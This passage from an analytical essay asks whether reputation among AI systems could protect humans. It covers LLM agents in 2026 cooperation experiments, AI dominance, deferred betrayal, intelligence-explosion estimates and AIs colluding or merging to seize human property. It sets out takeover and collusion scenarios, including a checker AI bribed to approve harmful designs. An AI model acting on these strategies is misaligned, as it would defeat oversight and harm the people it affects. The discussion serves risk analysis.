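The most encouraging results come from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a gossip system called ALIGN. In each round, a donor could give something up to provide a larger benefit to a recipient. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The two never met again, and each switched roles for the next round. The agents were prompted to care only about their own long-run payoff.

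Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models. Without gossip, in games with no fixed end, six of the models never gave anything, and the other two gave at most 36 per cent of the time. With gossip, every model gave at least 60 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 always gave when it could reason at length before answering.

The theory behind the game predicts this. A donor gives up *c* now and hopes to receive *b* in the next round. If it values a payoff next round at a fraction γ of one today, cooperation can last when γ is at least *c*/*b*. This is the same threshold as before, with patience in place of knowledge. But if the agents know which round is the last, a donor gains nothing by giving in that round, so it has no reason to give in the round before either, and cooperation should fail all the way back to the first round. In games with a known last round, reasoning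 models mostly refused to give even with gossip, much like the patient cheat at the tenth deal.

A model whose weights never change can therefore respond to the prospect of a bad reputation. These agents behaved better because they could read the public log and work out what others would do, even though, as Hu and colleagues point out, such a model learns nothing lasting from being punished. Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents lied. With most models, the honest agents still did better than two liars who defected every time, praised each other and slandered the rest.

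Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects of reputation in *CoopEval*. They tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. With nothing added to encourage cooperation, the models averaged 0.07. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised this to 0.59. When partners changed every round but could see each other's recent record, the average was 0.32, and when they could also see the records of their partners' past partners, it fell to 0.23. Contracts that moved payoffs between players did best, at 0.80, followed by letting players delegate their choices to a mediator, at 0.70.

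Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these reputation arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, if players see enough of the record and expect the game to go on long enough. The models used the records badly. A good reputation should bring a player more cooperation, but the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

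The results may differ from ALIGN's because the agents had different information. Tewolde and colleagues showed agents a list of moves from the last three rounds, while ALIGN's messages also included the recipient's opinion of the donor. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed beforehand on what the numbers meant. CoopEval also mixed different models, and its games had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

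*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether being watched changes what an agent does. It used five small models, three trained to reason at length and two trained mainly to follow instructions. Each model played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers with public scores from −5 to +5. In half the rounds, the prompt told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

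The models responded far more to other players' reputations than to their own. The reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and the instruction-tuned models did so 37 points more often. A public record raised the reasoning models' own cooperation by only 12 points and the instruction-tuned models' by 4. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4, perhaps because a trusting partner is easier to exploit.

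Short-sightedness may explain some of this. In a separate game of 30 rounds, Jung and colleagues reminded one reasoning model that the best move in a single round might not give the best total. The gap between its cooperation with generous and exploitative partners rose from 53 points to 80. The reminder didn't help an instruction-tuned model.

Training may have more effect than a reminder. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to trace how each action would change its reputation, and how that would change the way others treated it later. The agent reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation, while agents trained by standard methods settled on the same action in all circumstances. This bears on the objection about memory, because the effects of a bad reputation changed the agent's weights. However, the other players followed fixed rules,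 so the agent had to fit into a reputation system that already worked.

Reputation also depends on someone being willing to act on it. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which three players each decide whether to pay into a pool, which then grows and is shared equally. Cooperation was most stable under rules that have a player in good standing contribute if both others are in good standing and refuse if either isn't. Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players' choices, 50 times for each case. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing. Even after hints about why punishment can be useful, they only occasionally accepted a refusal aimed at a single player in bad standing. Wei and colleagues call the models overly forgiving. A bad reputation is less of a deterrent to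 an AI agent that expects to be forgiven.

Too little forgiveness can also be harmful. Under 12 of the 128 best sets of rules, once too many players in a group have bad reputations, almost everyone ends up with one and can't get rid of it. An AI stuck with a bad reputation has no good one to lose, so its reputation gives it no reason to avoid harming anyone.

All the models in these tests except Lin's agent date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may handle reputations better. A more lasting limitation is that the experiments only test how agents treat their peers. None includes a powerless third party whose treatment others judge. Every recipient in ALIGN becomes a donor in the next round, and every player in the other studies can affect someone else's payoff.

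ALIGN would be easy to adapt to include people who can only receive help. Under the strategy that supports cooperation in its theory, a donor helps anyone who hasn't been reported for refusing to help. People who never have anything to give never refuse anyone, so this rule would protect them too, provided they could post to the log and the agents believed them. Donors would need more patience, because some of their help would never be returned. But the agents could just as easily agree to ignore posts from anyone who never gives. An experiment with a few permanent recipients could show which rule the agents adopt, and what happens when those recipients can't post.

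### What an identity could attach to

One objection to Hu and colleagues is that companies have reputations too, even though they have no bodies and can replace all their staff. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's bad reputation hurts real people, such as shareholders who lose money and managers who lose their jobs. But this suggests that replaceable parts are not the main problem. Reputation can restrain a company as long as whoever chooses its parts is worse off when its reputation suffers. An AI that owned its wealth and chose its own software would be in that position.

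For today's agents, that someone could be the developer or the operator. Hu and colleagues accept that this works while operators are easy to find. They expect it to get harder as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail for agents that support themselves financially and have no human behind them.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to guarantee an owner, so they propose the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run, with its own name and assets. They also hope that owning something would push the company's AIs to organise themselves into a lasting unit with coherent goals. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create companies run entirely by AI agents. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), shows that for two thousand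 years non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace.

None of this would help the ten million people in the example. They are in the AI's power, and any human owner or officeholder probably is too. Reputation can protect them only if other AIs can recognise that AI without relying on a person who is accountable for it.

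Other AIs could hold a set of weights responsible. If one copy of a model clears a region, they might refuse to deal with any copy of it. One copy's conduct could then damage the reputation of a thousand others, which makes copying a liability. This is reasonable if reputation is treated as evidence of future behavior, since two copies with the same weights have much more in common than two employees of the same firm. But different prompts can make the copies behave differently, and a little more training gives a copy new weights.

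Hu and colleagues favour a stricter version, in which cryptography ties an agent's name to its exact contents, and any change resets its reputation. They admit that nobody knows which changes should count. If every new memory counts, no agent can keep a name long enough to value it. If only a new model counts, an actor can behave well for years and then change the agent's prompt without resetting its reputation.

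A deposit avoids most of these questions. Suppose the five AIs hold a deposit of 15 from the actor and keep it if they learn that the actor has mistreated its humans. Taking the land is worth 10, so the deposit deters the actor if the chance of discovery is above two in three. Hu and colleagues grant that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. The ten million people have no reason to mind that, but they do have reason to worry about the deposit's terms, because AIs that cared only about unpaid bills would write an agreement that didn't cover the mistreatment of humans.

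Writers who hope reputation will protect humans mostly imagine a different kind of AI, one that lasts for centuries and keeps the same goals. Such an AI would not drift between personas, and it would keep its own records because it needed them. Hu and colleagues doubt that better memory would solve the problem, since an agent that keeps learning also keeps changing. But an AI that wanted to preserve its goals would have reason to control those changes.

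However, stable goals might make renaming more attractive. An exposed human swindler needs a new life for himself, so a twin with a clean record would be little comfort. If an AI's only goal is to get data centres built, it doesn't matter to that goal which copy builds them. One copy could take the land and be blamed for it while another, under a different name, goes on buying chips.

### Small groups and the law

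In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested that reputation might be enough to make trade between humans and AIs work without contracts. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the A-corp proposal, agreed that reputation does a lot in the economy but argued that it builds on law. Amazon's ratings help people choose a seller, but someone who pays $6,000 for a home battery also knows that they can sue if it never arrives. Where reputation works without law, as in the cases Robert Ellickson describes in *Order Without Law*, the groups tend to be small and close-knit, and the same people make small deals with one another repeatedly.

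A world of five powerful AIs would fit part of that description. They would deal with one another constantly, and they would closely question a sixth that suddenly appeared in control of a region. An agent could change its name much more easily in an economy with millions of agents, where unfamiliar ones arrive all the time.

But the deals would be large. Filan guessed that informal arrangements with other people, such as a promise to come to a party, work about 80 per cent of the time, which is good enough when little is at stake. An AI deciding whether to take a region from ten million people would have far more to gain from breaking its word than a guest who skips a party, and there might be no court to side with the residents.

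## One dominant AI and no observer able to respond

The five AIs that trade with the actor may not all stay strong enough to punish it. With all five watching, mistreating the ten million people in its region would save the actor 10 but lose it an expected 40 in trade, 8 from each observer. If one observer goes bankrupt, or falls so far behind that it has nothing the actor wants, the expected loss drops to 32. With two capable observers left, the loss is 16, which is still more than the 10 saved, so the actor leaves the people alone. With only one left, the loss is 8, so the actor takes the land even though it still values that rival's trade.

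### How much power counts as dominance

Most writers describe this situation with two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to take over the world (Bostrom 2014, *Superintelligence*). The result might be a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory.

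A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or several AIs that act as one. It may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if space colonies or aliens were within reach.

The number of agents in the world is therefore a poor guide to how safe humans are. A singleton might have a million AIs under it, none of which would count as a capable observer. The actor can also come to need its observers less while their number stays the same. Suppose all five survive, but the actor learns to make most of its own chips, so that dealing with each observer is worth 4 to it instead of 20. Together they can now threaten it with an expected loss of only 8, so it takes the land.

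A single observer can be enough to protect the humans if the actor has a great deal to lose. With the other numbers unchanged, dealings with that observer must be worth more than 25 to the actor. An observer with missiles could threaten a far greater loss. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that world domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the winner might have to be safe from every present and future attack. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview about AI and nuclear weapons, even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave a rival able to do enormous damage, and nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target.

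But a rival that can do enormous damage protects the humans only if it is also willing to do that damage for their sake. It would probably fire its missiles if the actor invaded, but probably not if the actor cleared ten million people off their farms. In the condition for restraint, *b* would be huge and *d* close to zero.

It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether anyone had a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's idea hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. An AI might have similar doubts about its own position, and those doubts would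 protect people for a while. If it is 70 per cent sure that none of the five can harm it, it still expects to lose 0.3 × 40 = 12 by mistreating the humans, which is more than the 10 it would gain.

### Good conduct with an end date

An AI that expects to become dominant has a reputational reason to behave well only until it becomes dominant. Spread over ten years, the 10 from the land is 1 a year and the 40 in lost trade is 4 a year. If the actor expects to overtake everyone in five years, it does best to wait. It gives up 5 from the land, keeps trade worth 20, and takes the land when nobody can object.

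The observers can make the same calculation. Good treatment today can't tell them whether the actor is honest or is waiting for a chance to cheat. Let *p* be the chance that the actor becomes dominant and then does as it likes with the observers, whatever its record. In that case its record doesn't predict its conduct, so the record should affect their willingness to deal only in proportion to 1 − *p*, and *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − *p*). If *p* is one half, five observers can still threaten the actor with a loss of 20, but two can threaten it with only 8. That is no longer enough to deter it, even though no one will be dominant for years.

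The problem gets worse if everybody knows the date. Good conduct in the final year earns no reward, so it can fail in that year, then in the year before, and so on back to the present. Cooperation mostly failed this way among the reasoning models in the gossip experiments when they knew which round was the last. Game theorists call this unravelling too, although here it runs backwards through time rather than from one region to the next as they open up to inspectors.

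Cooperation can last if agents don't know when one of them will become dominant. Under the rule from those experiments, if helping takes 1 from the giver and is worth 4 to the receiver, cooperation can last as long as agents value the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. Suppose they value it at 0.9, and each round there is a 50 per cent chance that one agent becomes dominant and the game ends. That lowers the value to 0.45, which is still well above 0.25. Cooperation would become impossible only if the chance exceeded 72 per cent a round.

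Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, accept that people in real life rarely know which round is the last, but argue that it is sometimes obvious because one side has become so strong that it can break a deal without fear of retaliation. Their example is European powers driving Native Americans off land guaranteed to them by treaty. But the blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that after Andrew Jackson's administration removed the Cherokees and others from their treaty lands, other tribes found it much harder to take American offers seriously, and the Indian Wars became more costly. The United States still had to deal with others after its last round with the Cherokees, whereas a dominant AI would have no one else to deal with.

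Observers who see a rival pulling ahead may act against it as well as discount its good record. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could push rivals into preemptive action. An AI approaching dominance would then have a strong reason to look harmless. Its rivals would also have a new reason to watch how it treats its humans, since the rivals might soon be just as helpless. If mistreating the humans at that stage could provoke an attack, *d* might rise steeply before falling to zero, so people might be safest shortly before they lost all protection.

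### Promises to a side with nothing left to offer

The AI could promise to keep treating humans well after it no longer has to. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory negotiating with its own AI while a reckless competitor is two months away from building one that would destroy them both. The laboratory offers to let its AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a good future for humanity. Both sides would gain from the deal, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break it.

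They give two reasons. First, people often keep promises even when they would gain by cheating, and the usual explanation is that a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to work out when our reputation is really at stake. Training an AI is a different process and may not produce the same dislike. Second, the AI will have no practical reason to keep its word, because once it is superintelligent, humans can neither punish it nor offer it anything it needs.

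The AI would want to be able to bind its later self to its promises. In the running example, if a promise that others believe gains the AI 40 and keeping it loses it 10, the power to make such a promise is worth 30. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a binding commitment might be possible, but they object that humans could not distinguish it from a lie or an honest mistake. A young AI may sincerely misjudge what it will want when it is far more intelligent, and most adults don't feel they have to keep promises they made at the age of four. Having the AI design its own safeguards would not help, since an AI clever enough to build good ones could also build in a way around them.

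Turchin approaches the same problem through Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert who can pay for a lift only after reaching town. Once in town, the traveller has no reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this will give a lift only to a traveller who really would pay. In Turchin's version, humanity is the driver and the AI is the traveller. People would not build an AI if they expected no kindness from it, so an AI does better to be the kind that would treat them kindly once built.

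This works only if the driver can tell who will pay and leaves the others in the desert. Humans can't yet tell which AIs would reward them in return for being released, and they may not be willing to hold back the others. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could look back and conclude that humans would have released any AI, so it has no reason to reward them for releasing this one. Turchin admits that if one developer holds back, another may build an AI half a year later, but answers that it would be a different AI with different goals. That explains why an AI might care which developer wins, but it doesn't help humans recognise an AI that will reward them.

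Turchin also argues that an AI which plans to build a successor must find a way to bind it, and might do so by setting an example. Such an AI would have good reason to look for a way, but any it found would let it pass on whatever goals it chose, and it could leave out a promise to humans.

Other AIs may be better able than we are to secure a commitment from the actor. They might understand it well enough to check a commitment, and while they are still strong, they could refuse to let it grow without one. But they would be bargaining for themselves. The ten million people would get a lasting promise only if some AI demanded one for them while it still had bargaining power.

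### How likely one winner is

The usual reason for expecting one AI to pull far ahead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, and the improved AI does that research faster. A software intelligence explosion relies on better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed, so it could be over before anyone had time to build new chip factories.

The best-known model, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, depends on a number called *r*. As guive explains, *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* expresses this as a formula in which doubling the input multiplies the output by 2ʳ.

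Suppose AIs do all the research, and doubling their efficiency lets twice as many of them run on the same chips. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is 2, the workforce quadruples with each doubling of research, so the next doubling takes half as long, the one after that a quarter as long, and progress explodes. If *r* is 1, the workforce doubles and every doubling of research takes the same time. If *r* is one half, the workforce grows by only about 40 per cent, each doubling of research takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress slows.

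Based on very noisy historical estimates, guive thinks *r* in AI is about as likely to be above 1 as below it. But during the period those estimates cover, researchers also had more chips and more data each year. In a software explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed and the AI would have to produce its own data, which is possible in chess but not in geography. For that reason, guive puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

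Other estimates are higher. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates once AI can do all AI research, and about a 20 per cent chance that ten or more years of progress would happen in one year. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way.

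Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single *r* combines two requirements that should be separated. AIs must gain capability, meaning they can do more kinds of research task, and efficiency, meaning they get more done per chip on the tasks they can already do. A million copies of an AI are no help with a task that none of them can do, and new abilities don't help much if the same chips have to cover ever more tasks. Capability and efficiency therefore each have their own *r*, and both must be above 1.

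Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is only just high enough for an explosion, and its plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's simulations, which allowed for the uncertainty in every input, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of runs. That share rose from zero in the fifth of runs where efficiency improved most slowly to 85 per cent in the fifth where it improved fastest.

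Much of the gap between 49 per cent and guive's 5 to 10 per cent may be due to what the chips are used for. Tadepalli counts the chips that run the automated researchers but not those needed for experiments and for training new models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. The answer depended on the model the paper used. If researchers have to run experiments at the scale of the largest AI systems, extra labour is of little use without extra chips, and a software explosion may stall. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. If they do, 49 per cent is too high as an overall estimate.

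Several AIs could still remain after an intelligence explosion, especially if it was slow enough for others to copy the leader. In Katja Grace's 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even if a billion-dollar project became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in seizing everyone else's. He made an exception for rapid change that surprised the world. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly have 90 per cent.

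One side could also come to dominate without any explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, models two competing economies, a leader and a follower. The leader's AI does more work, learns from it and earns money to buy more hardware. In some simulations, this turns a modest lead into a permanent one. In others, technology spreads and the follower catches up. Sytsma finds that the follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small. At that stage, observers can also still make credible threats. The model assumes that AI systems do as their owners want, so the winner is an economy rather than an AI that has escaped control.

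None of these figures is the probability that one AI will dominate. Bostrom came closest to giving one in 2005, when he wrote that he thought life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but his term "singleton" also covers a democratic world republic.

In late 2026 the leading AI developers were close in capability. Zvi's *AI #195* reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index, the ECI, and trailed it by three points on another index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These scores cover only released models, and companies use new systems internally before releasing them. A short lead would also matter more if progress sped up. At ten times the current pace, a developer two months behind its rival would be missing progress that now takes twenty months.

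### Observers nobody can see

An AI that dominates Earth might still worry about powerful entities beyond it. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that there probably is a "cosmic host", meaning one or more entities whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. If the host has norms, a new superintelligence would have a selfish reason to follow them, because it might meet the host one day. The host could also predict how the AI behaves where the host can't reach it, and reward or punish that behaviour by acting in places the AI cares about.

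Turchin describes an early attempt to use this idea. In 2007 Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would run copies of possible rogue AIs in simulations and switch off any copy that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI could then never be sure it wasn't one of the copies. The weakness, Turchin says, is that the rogue AI may not believe anyone will ever build the friendly one.

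A cosmic host also might not want humans to do well. Bostrom raises the possibility that AIs which escape their makers' control tend to end up with the same goal. A host made up mostly of such AIs might welcome another one.

How much an AI cares about unseen observers depends partly on how it makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would bring about. It might spare humans because aliens could arrive and find evidence of what it did, or because a simulator could switch it off. But it would ignore a host that only predicts its behavior and can never be affected by it. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken. That might be sparing humans, if doing so suggests that AIs of this kind get along with one another, or taking everything, if ruthless AIs are the ones that survive.

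Functional decision theory has an agent choose as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. An AI that spares its own makers would then in effect also be choosing that similar AIs elsewhere spare theirs, and this is its strongest reason for mercy. But the reason holds only if somebody powerful wants those makers spared. If none of the AIs cares about its makers and nobody else does either, the policy that suits all the AIs is to take everything.

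Turchin also considers the objection that wagers of this kind are symmetrical. Suppose sparing humanity takes a millionth of the AI's resources. Let *x* be the chance that the AI loses everything because it harmed humans, and *y* the chance that it loses everything because it spared them. Sparing them is the better choice only if *x* − *y* is more than one in a million. If *x* and *y* are both one in a thousand, the AI should take the land, even though the expected loss from harming humans is a thousand times the resources needed to spare them. The chance *y* could be above zero because the simulators might be looking for a ruthless AI, or because hostile aliens might be expanding towards Earth and the AI would need all its resources for defence.

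Turchin answers that the two sides don't cancel out, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later, while one that kills them can't undo it. That is a good reason to keep humans alive while the AI is unsure who is watching, but a much weaker reason to leave ten million people on their farms, since the AI could move them and put them back if it turned out to be wrong. The AI also may not stay unsure, as some of the selfish reasons for following cosmic norms may, Bostrom notes, depend on kinds of uncertainty that disappear as a civilisation learns more.

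## Agreements among AI systems that leave humans out

Even if no AI dominates, humans can lose their protection when several equally strong AIs act together. Suppose there are six, and everything humans own is worth 60 to whoever takes it. Each AI trades with the other five, and each of those partners is worth 20 to it. For simplicity, assume that every AI would learn of a seizure at once, and that any AI that objected would stop all trade with the culprit. An AI that seizes everything alone gains 60 but loses five partners worth 100 in total, so it ends up 40 worse off. If all six seize the holdings together and share them equally, each gains 10 and keeps its trading partners, since none of them objects.

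### A rule that stops one AI but not six

An arrangement is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its behavior while the others carry on as before. Leaving humans alone is a Nash equilibrium here, because an AI that broke the rule by itself would lose 40. A strong equilibrium also requires that no group of players, whatever its size, can make all its members better off by changing together. Leaving humans alone isn't a strong equilibrium, but only because all six players would be better off if they changed together.

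| AIs that take part | Share for each | Trade each loses | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | −50 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | −40 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | −25 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

A single AI that stays out is therefore enough to protect humans, provided the other five believe it would cut them off. They may not believe this, because cutting off five partners worth 20 each would lose the sixth AI 100, while joining the theft would gain it 10. When there is only one thief, each of the other AIs loses just 20 by punishing it.

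Thieves often cheat each other, so game theorists also use a test called coalition-proofness, which ignores any joint plan that some of its members would then want to break. The AIs' plan to take human property passes this test because breaking it would leave them worse off. An AI that kept all 60 for itself would gain an extra 50 but lose 100 in trade. Five AIs that cut out the sixth would get 12 each instead of 10, but each would lose a partner worth 20. The concern for reputation that used to protect humans would now make the AIs keep their agreement with each other.

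It also wouldn't help if the AIs valued trading with each other more. If each partner were worth 200, a lone thief would end up 940 worse off, but six AIs acting together would still gain 10 each. In the condition for restraint, *b* would be ten times as large, but *d* would be zero. A selfish AI might still hold back for fear that the others would turn on it next.

### Why AIs might agree with each other and not with us

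The example shows that such an agreement would benefit the AIs that made it, but not that AIs would reach it. Yudkowsky thinks they would. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity, and says the natural outcome is that the 20 cooperate with each other and not with us. He argues that we couldn't take part in their deals because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

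Yudkowsky applies the same argument to plans for playing AIs off against each other. Suppose one AI designs tiny machines for us and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve designs that are bad for us. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

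Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, finds this plausible but thinks a more ordinary advantage would be enough. Powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones. Ruthenis imagines a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two rival colonial nations against each other by offering one of them local knowledge and help with a trap in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet many times before the tribe's next meeting with its chosen ally. The ally hints at the offer to win some other argument, the rival grows suspicious, and the trap becomes less likely to work. Eventually the rival makes a better counter-offer and the two nations share the territory.

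The two nations do not have to like each other for this to happen. The tribe loses because it misses most of the meetings where the others improve their deal. An AI could include humans in the negotiations, but Ruthenis asks why it would want another party to share with. In the example, splitting 60 equally among seven parties instead of six would reduce each share from 10 to about 8.6.

The story is invented, and real colonial powers didn't always reach agreement so easily. Britain and France fought over North America for decades, and both looked for native allies while the contest lasted. Rivalry can give a weak party some bargaining power if it has something to offer in a fight, but the ten million people in the earlier example have nothing the AIs need.

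The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares human ownership in a world of superintelligences to a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the arrangement wouldn't last, though they don't claim to know how or when the people would take over. It is reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing the path to it, but this prediction depends on the people wanting what the mice have. It would be less certain if some of the people were devoted to the mice.

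### Contracts, understandings and mergers

AIs could act together in three ways, each with different requirements. One is an explicit agreement, in which they discuss and settle terms. This requires a way to communicate, a division that all of them accept, and a way to punish cheats. In the example, the threatened punishment is losing trade.

AIs can reach a tacit agreement through their actions, without any of them proposing it. One AI might take a few farms and wait. If the others do nothing, it takes a few more, and they start doing the same in their own regions. The AIs must be able to see and respond to what the others do, and this works best if there is an obvious way to divide things up, such as by region. A tacit agreement is riskier for whoever goes first. If the first AI expects to gain a share worth 10 when the others go along, and to lose 100 in trade when they don't, trying is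 worthwhile only if the chance of a bad reaction is below one in eleven. An AI that could ask the others first wouldn't have to take that risk.

Very capable AIs might be able to coordinate without communication or trial and error. Ruthenis describes an argument that better reasoners think more alike, because there is a best way to decide for any given situation and goal. Each AI could then choose as if it were deciding for all of them, as in functional decision theory. Humans reason differently, so an AI could infer much less about our decisions from its own. The argument holds only if AIs reason very similarly, however different their goals are, and nobody has shown that they will.

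The most far-reaching agreement AIs could make is to merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with not knowing everything about each other. Merging avoids much of this, but they still have to manage employees whose interests differ from the company's. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which seems easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

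Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one in this way. AIs that could rewrite themselves might instead all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done it. But this process might stop when only two blocs were left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

Dai replied to the economist Robin Hanson in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson had compared humans in a world of robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country whose people obey the law. Similarly, Hanson argued, we could live comfortably off our property if robots used the same law among themselves as with us. Dai answered that AIs which can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the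 laws that protect us.

Dai also pointed out that an AI that people can shut down or change can't easily merge with one that they can't. The AIs that are safest for humans could then be left out of mergers and fall behind. This would be especially bad for reputation-based protection, because those AIs are also the most likely to object when others mistreat humans.

A merger of AI systems needn't be bad for humans if one of the systems cares about them. If only one of six AIs cared about humans, a successor that gave all six AIs' goals equal weight would still put some weight on human welfare. Humans wouldn't have to take part in the negotiation, but they would need a participant that wanted them to do well and had enough power to bargain for it.

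### What could keep the AIs apart

Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building advanced AI as many specialised services instead of a single agent, thinks people assume too readily that AI systems will collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he writes that collusion is easier when the parties are few and similar, and when they can talk freely and watch one another over many rounds. It is also easier when a few defectors can't spoil the plan, and when everyone knows that all these conditions hold. Drexler proposes building systems with the opposite conditions. Many different AIs would suggest plans, others would compete to find faults in them, and none would have more information or contact with the rest than its task required.

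This is a good answer to the claim that AIs must always collude. But it is much less useful for reputation-based protection, which needs AIs to meet repeatedly, see what the others do and tell each other about it. By Drexler's own account, those conditions would also make it easiest for them to agree to take what we have. Humans who were already in an AI's power also wouldn't be able to decide which AIs talk to each other.

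Drexler's points about numbers and defectors still apply. Suppose each AI has a 5 per cent chance of being a stickler that refuses to take part and cuts off trade with everyone who does. With six AIs, each one that takes part expects to lose 5 × 0.05 × 20 = 5 in trade and gains at least 10. With 20 AIs and everything else the same, it expects to lose 19 × 0.05 × 20 = 19 and gains about 3. Humans would be much safer with 20 AIs, unless the AIs could find out beforehand who the sticklers were. In that case, they could go ahead whenever there were none, which would be 74 per cent of the time with six AIs and 36 per cent of the time with 20.

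The AIs might also fail to agree on shares. If each insists on 12, their claims add up to 72, but there is only 60 to divide. An AI knows better than its rivals how well it would manage without a deal, and can gain by exaggerating this. Even after they agree, an AI that expects to outgrow the others may not keep to equal shares. Building a joint successor doesn't remove this problem, because each AI might try to tilt the successor's goals. Ruthenis admits this but expects AIs to cope, since human states sometimes keep treaties.

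Humans wouldn't necessarily be safe if bargaining failed, because the AIs could fight over the property instead. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) treats a catastrophic breakdown in bargaining between AI systems as an existential risk in itself, one that aligning the systems would not sufficiently address.

The most hopeful objection came from a commenter on Ruthenis's essay, who argued that AIs with no regard for humans have no natural loyalty to each other either, while AIs partly aligned with us have that in common. The commenter suggested that the partly aligned AIs could form a coalition around humanity, much as the Allies in the Second World War united around democracy, and that the rest would form a rival coalition of convenience.

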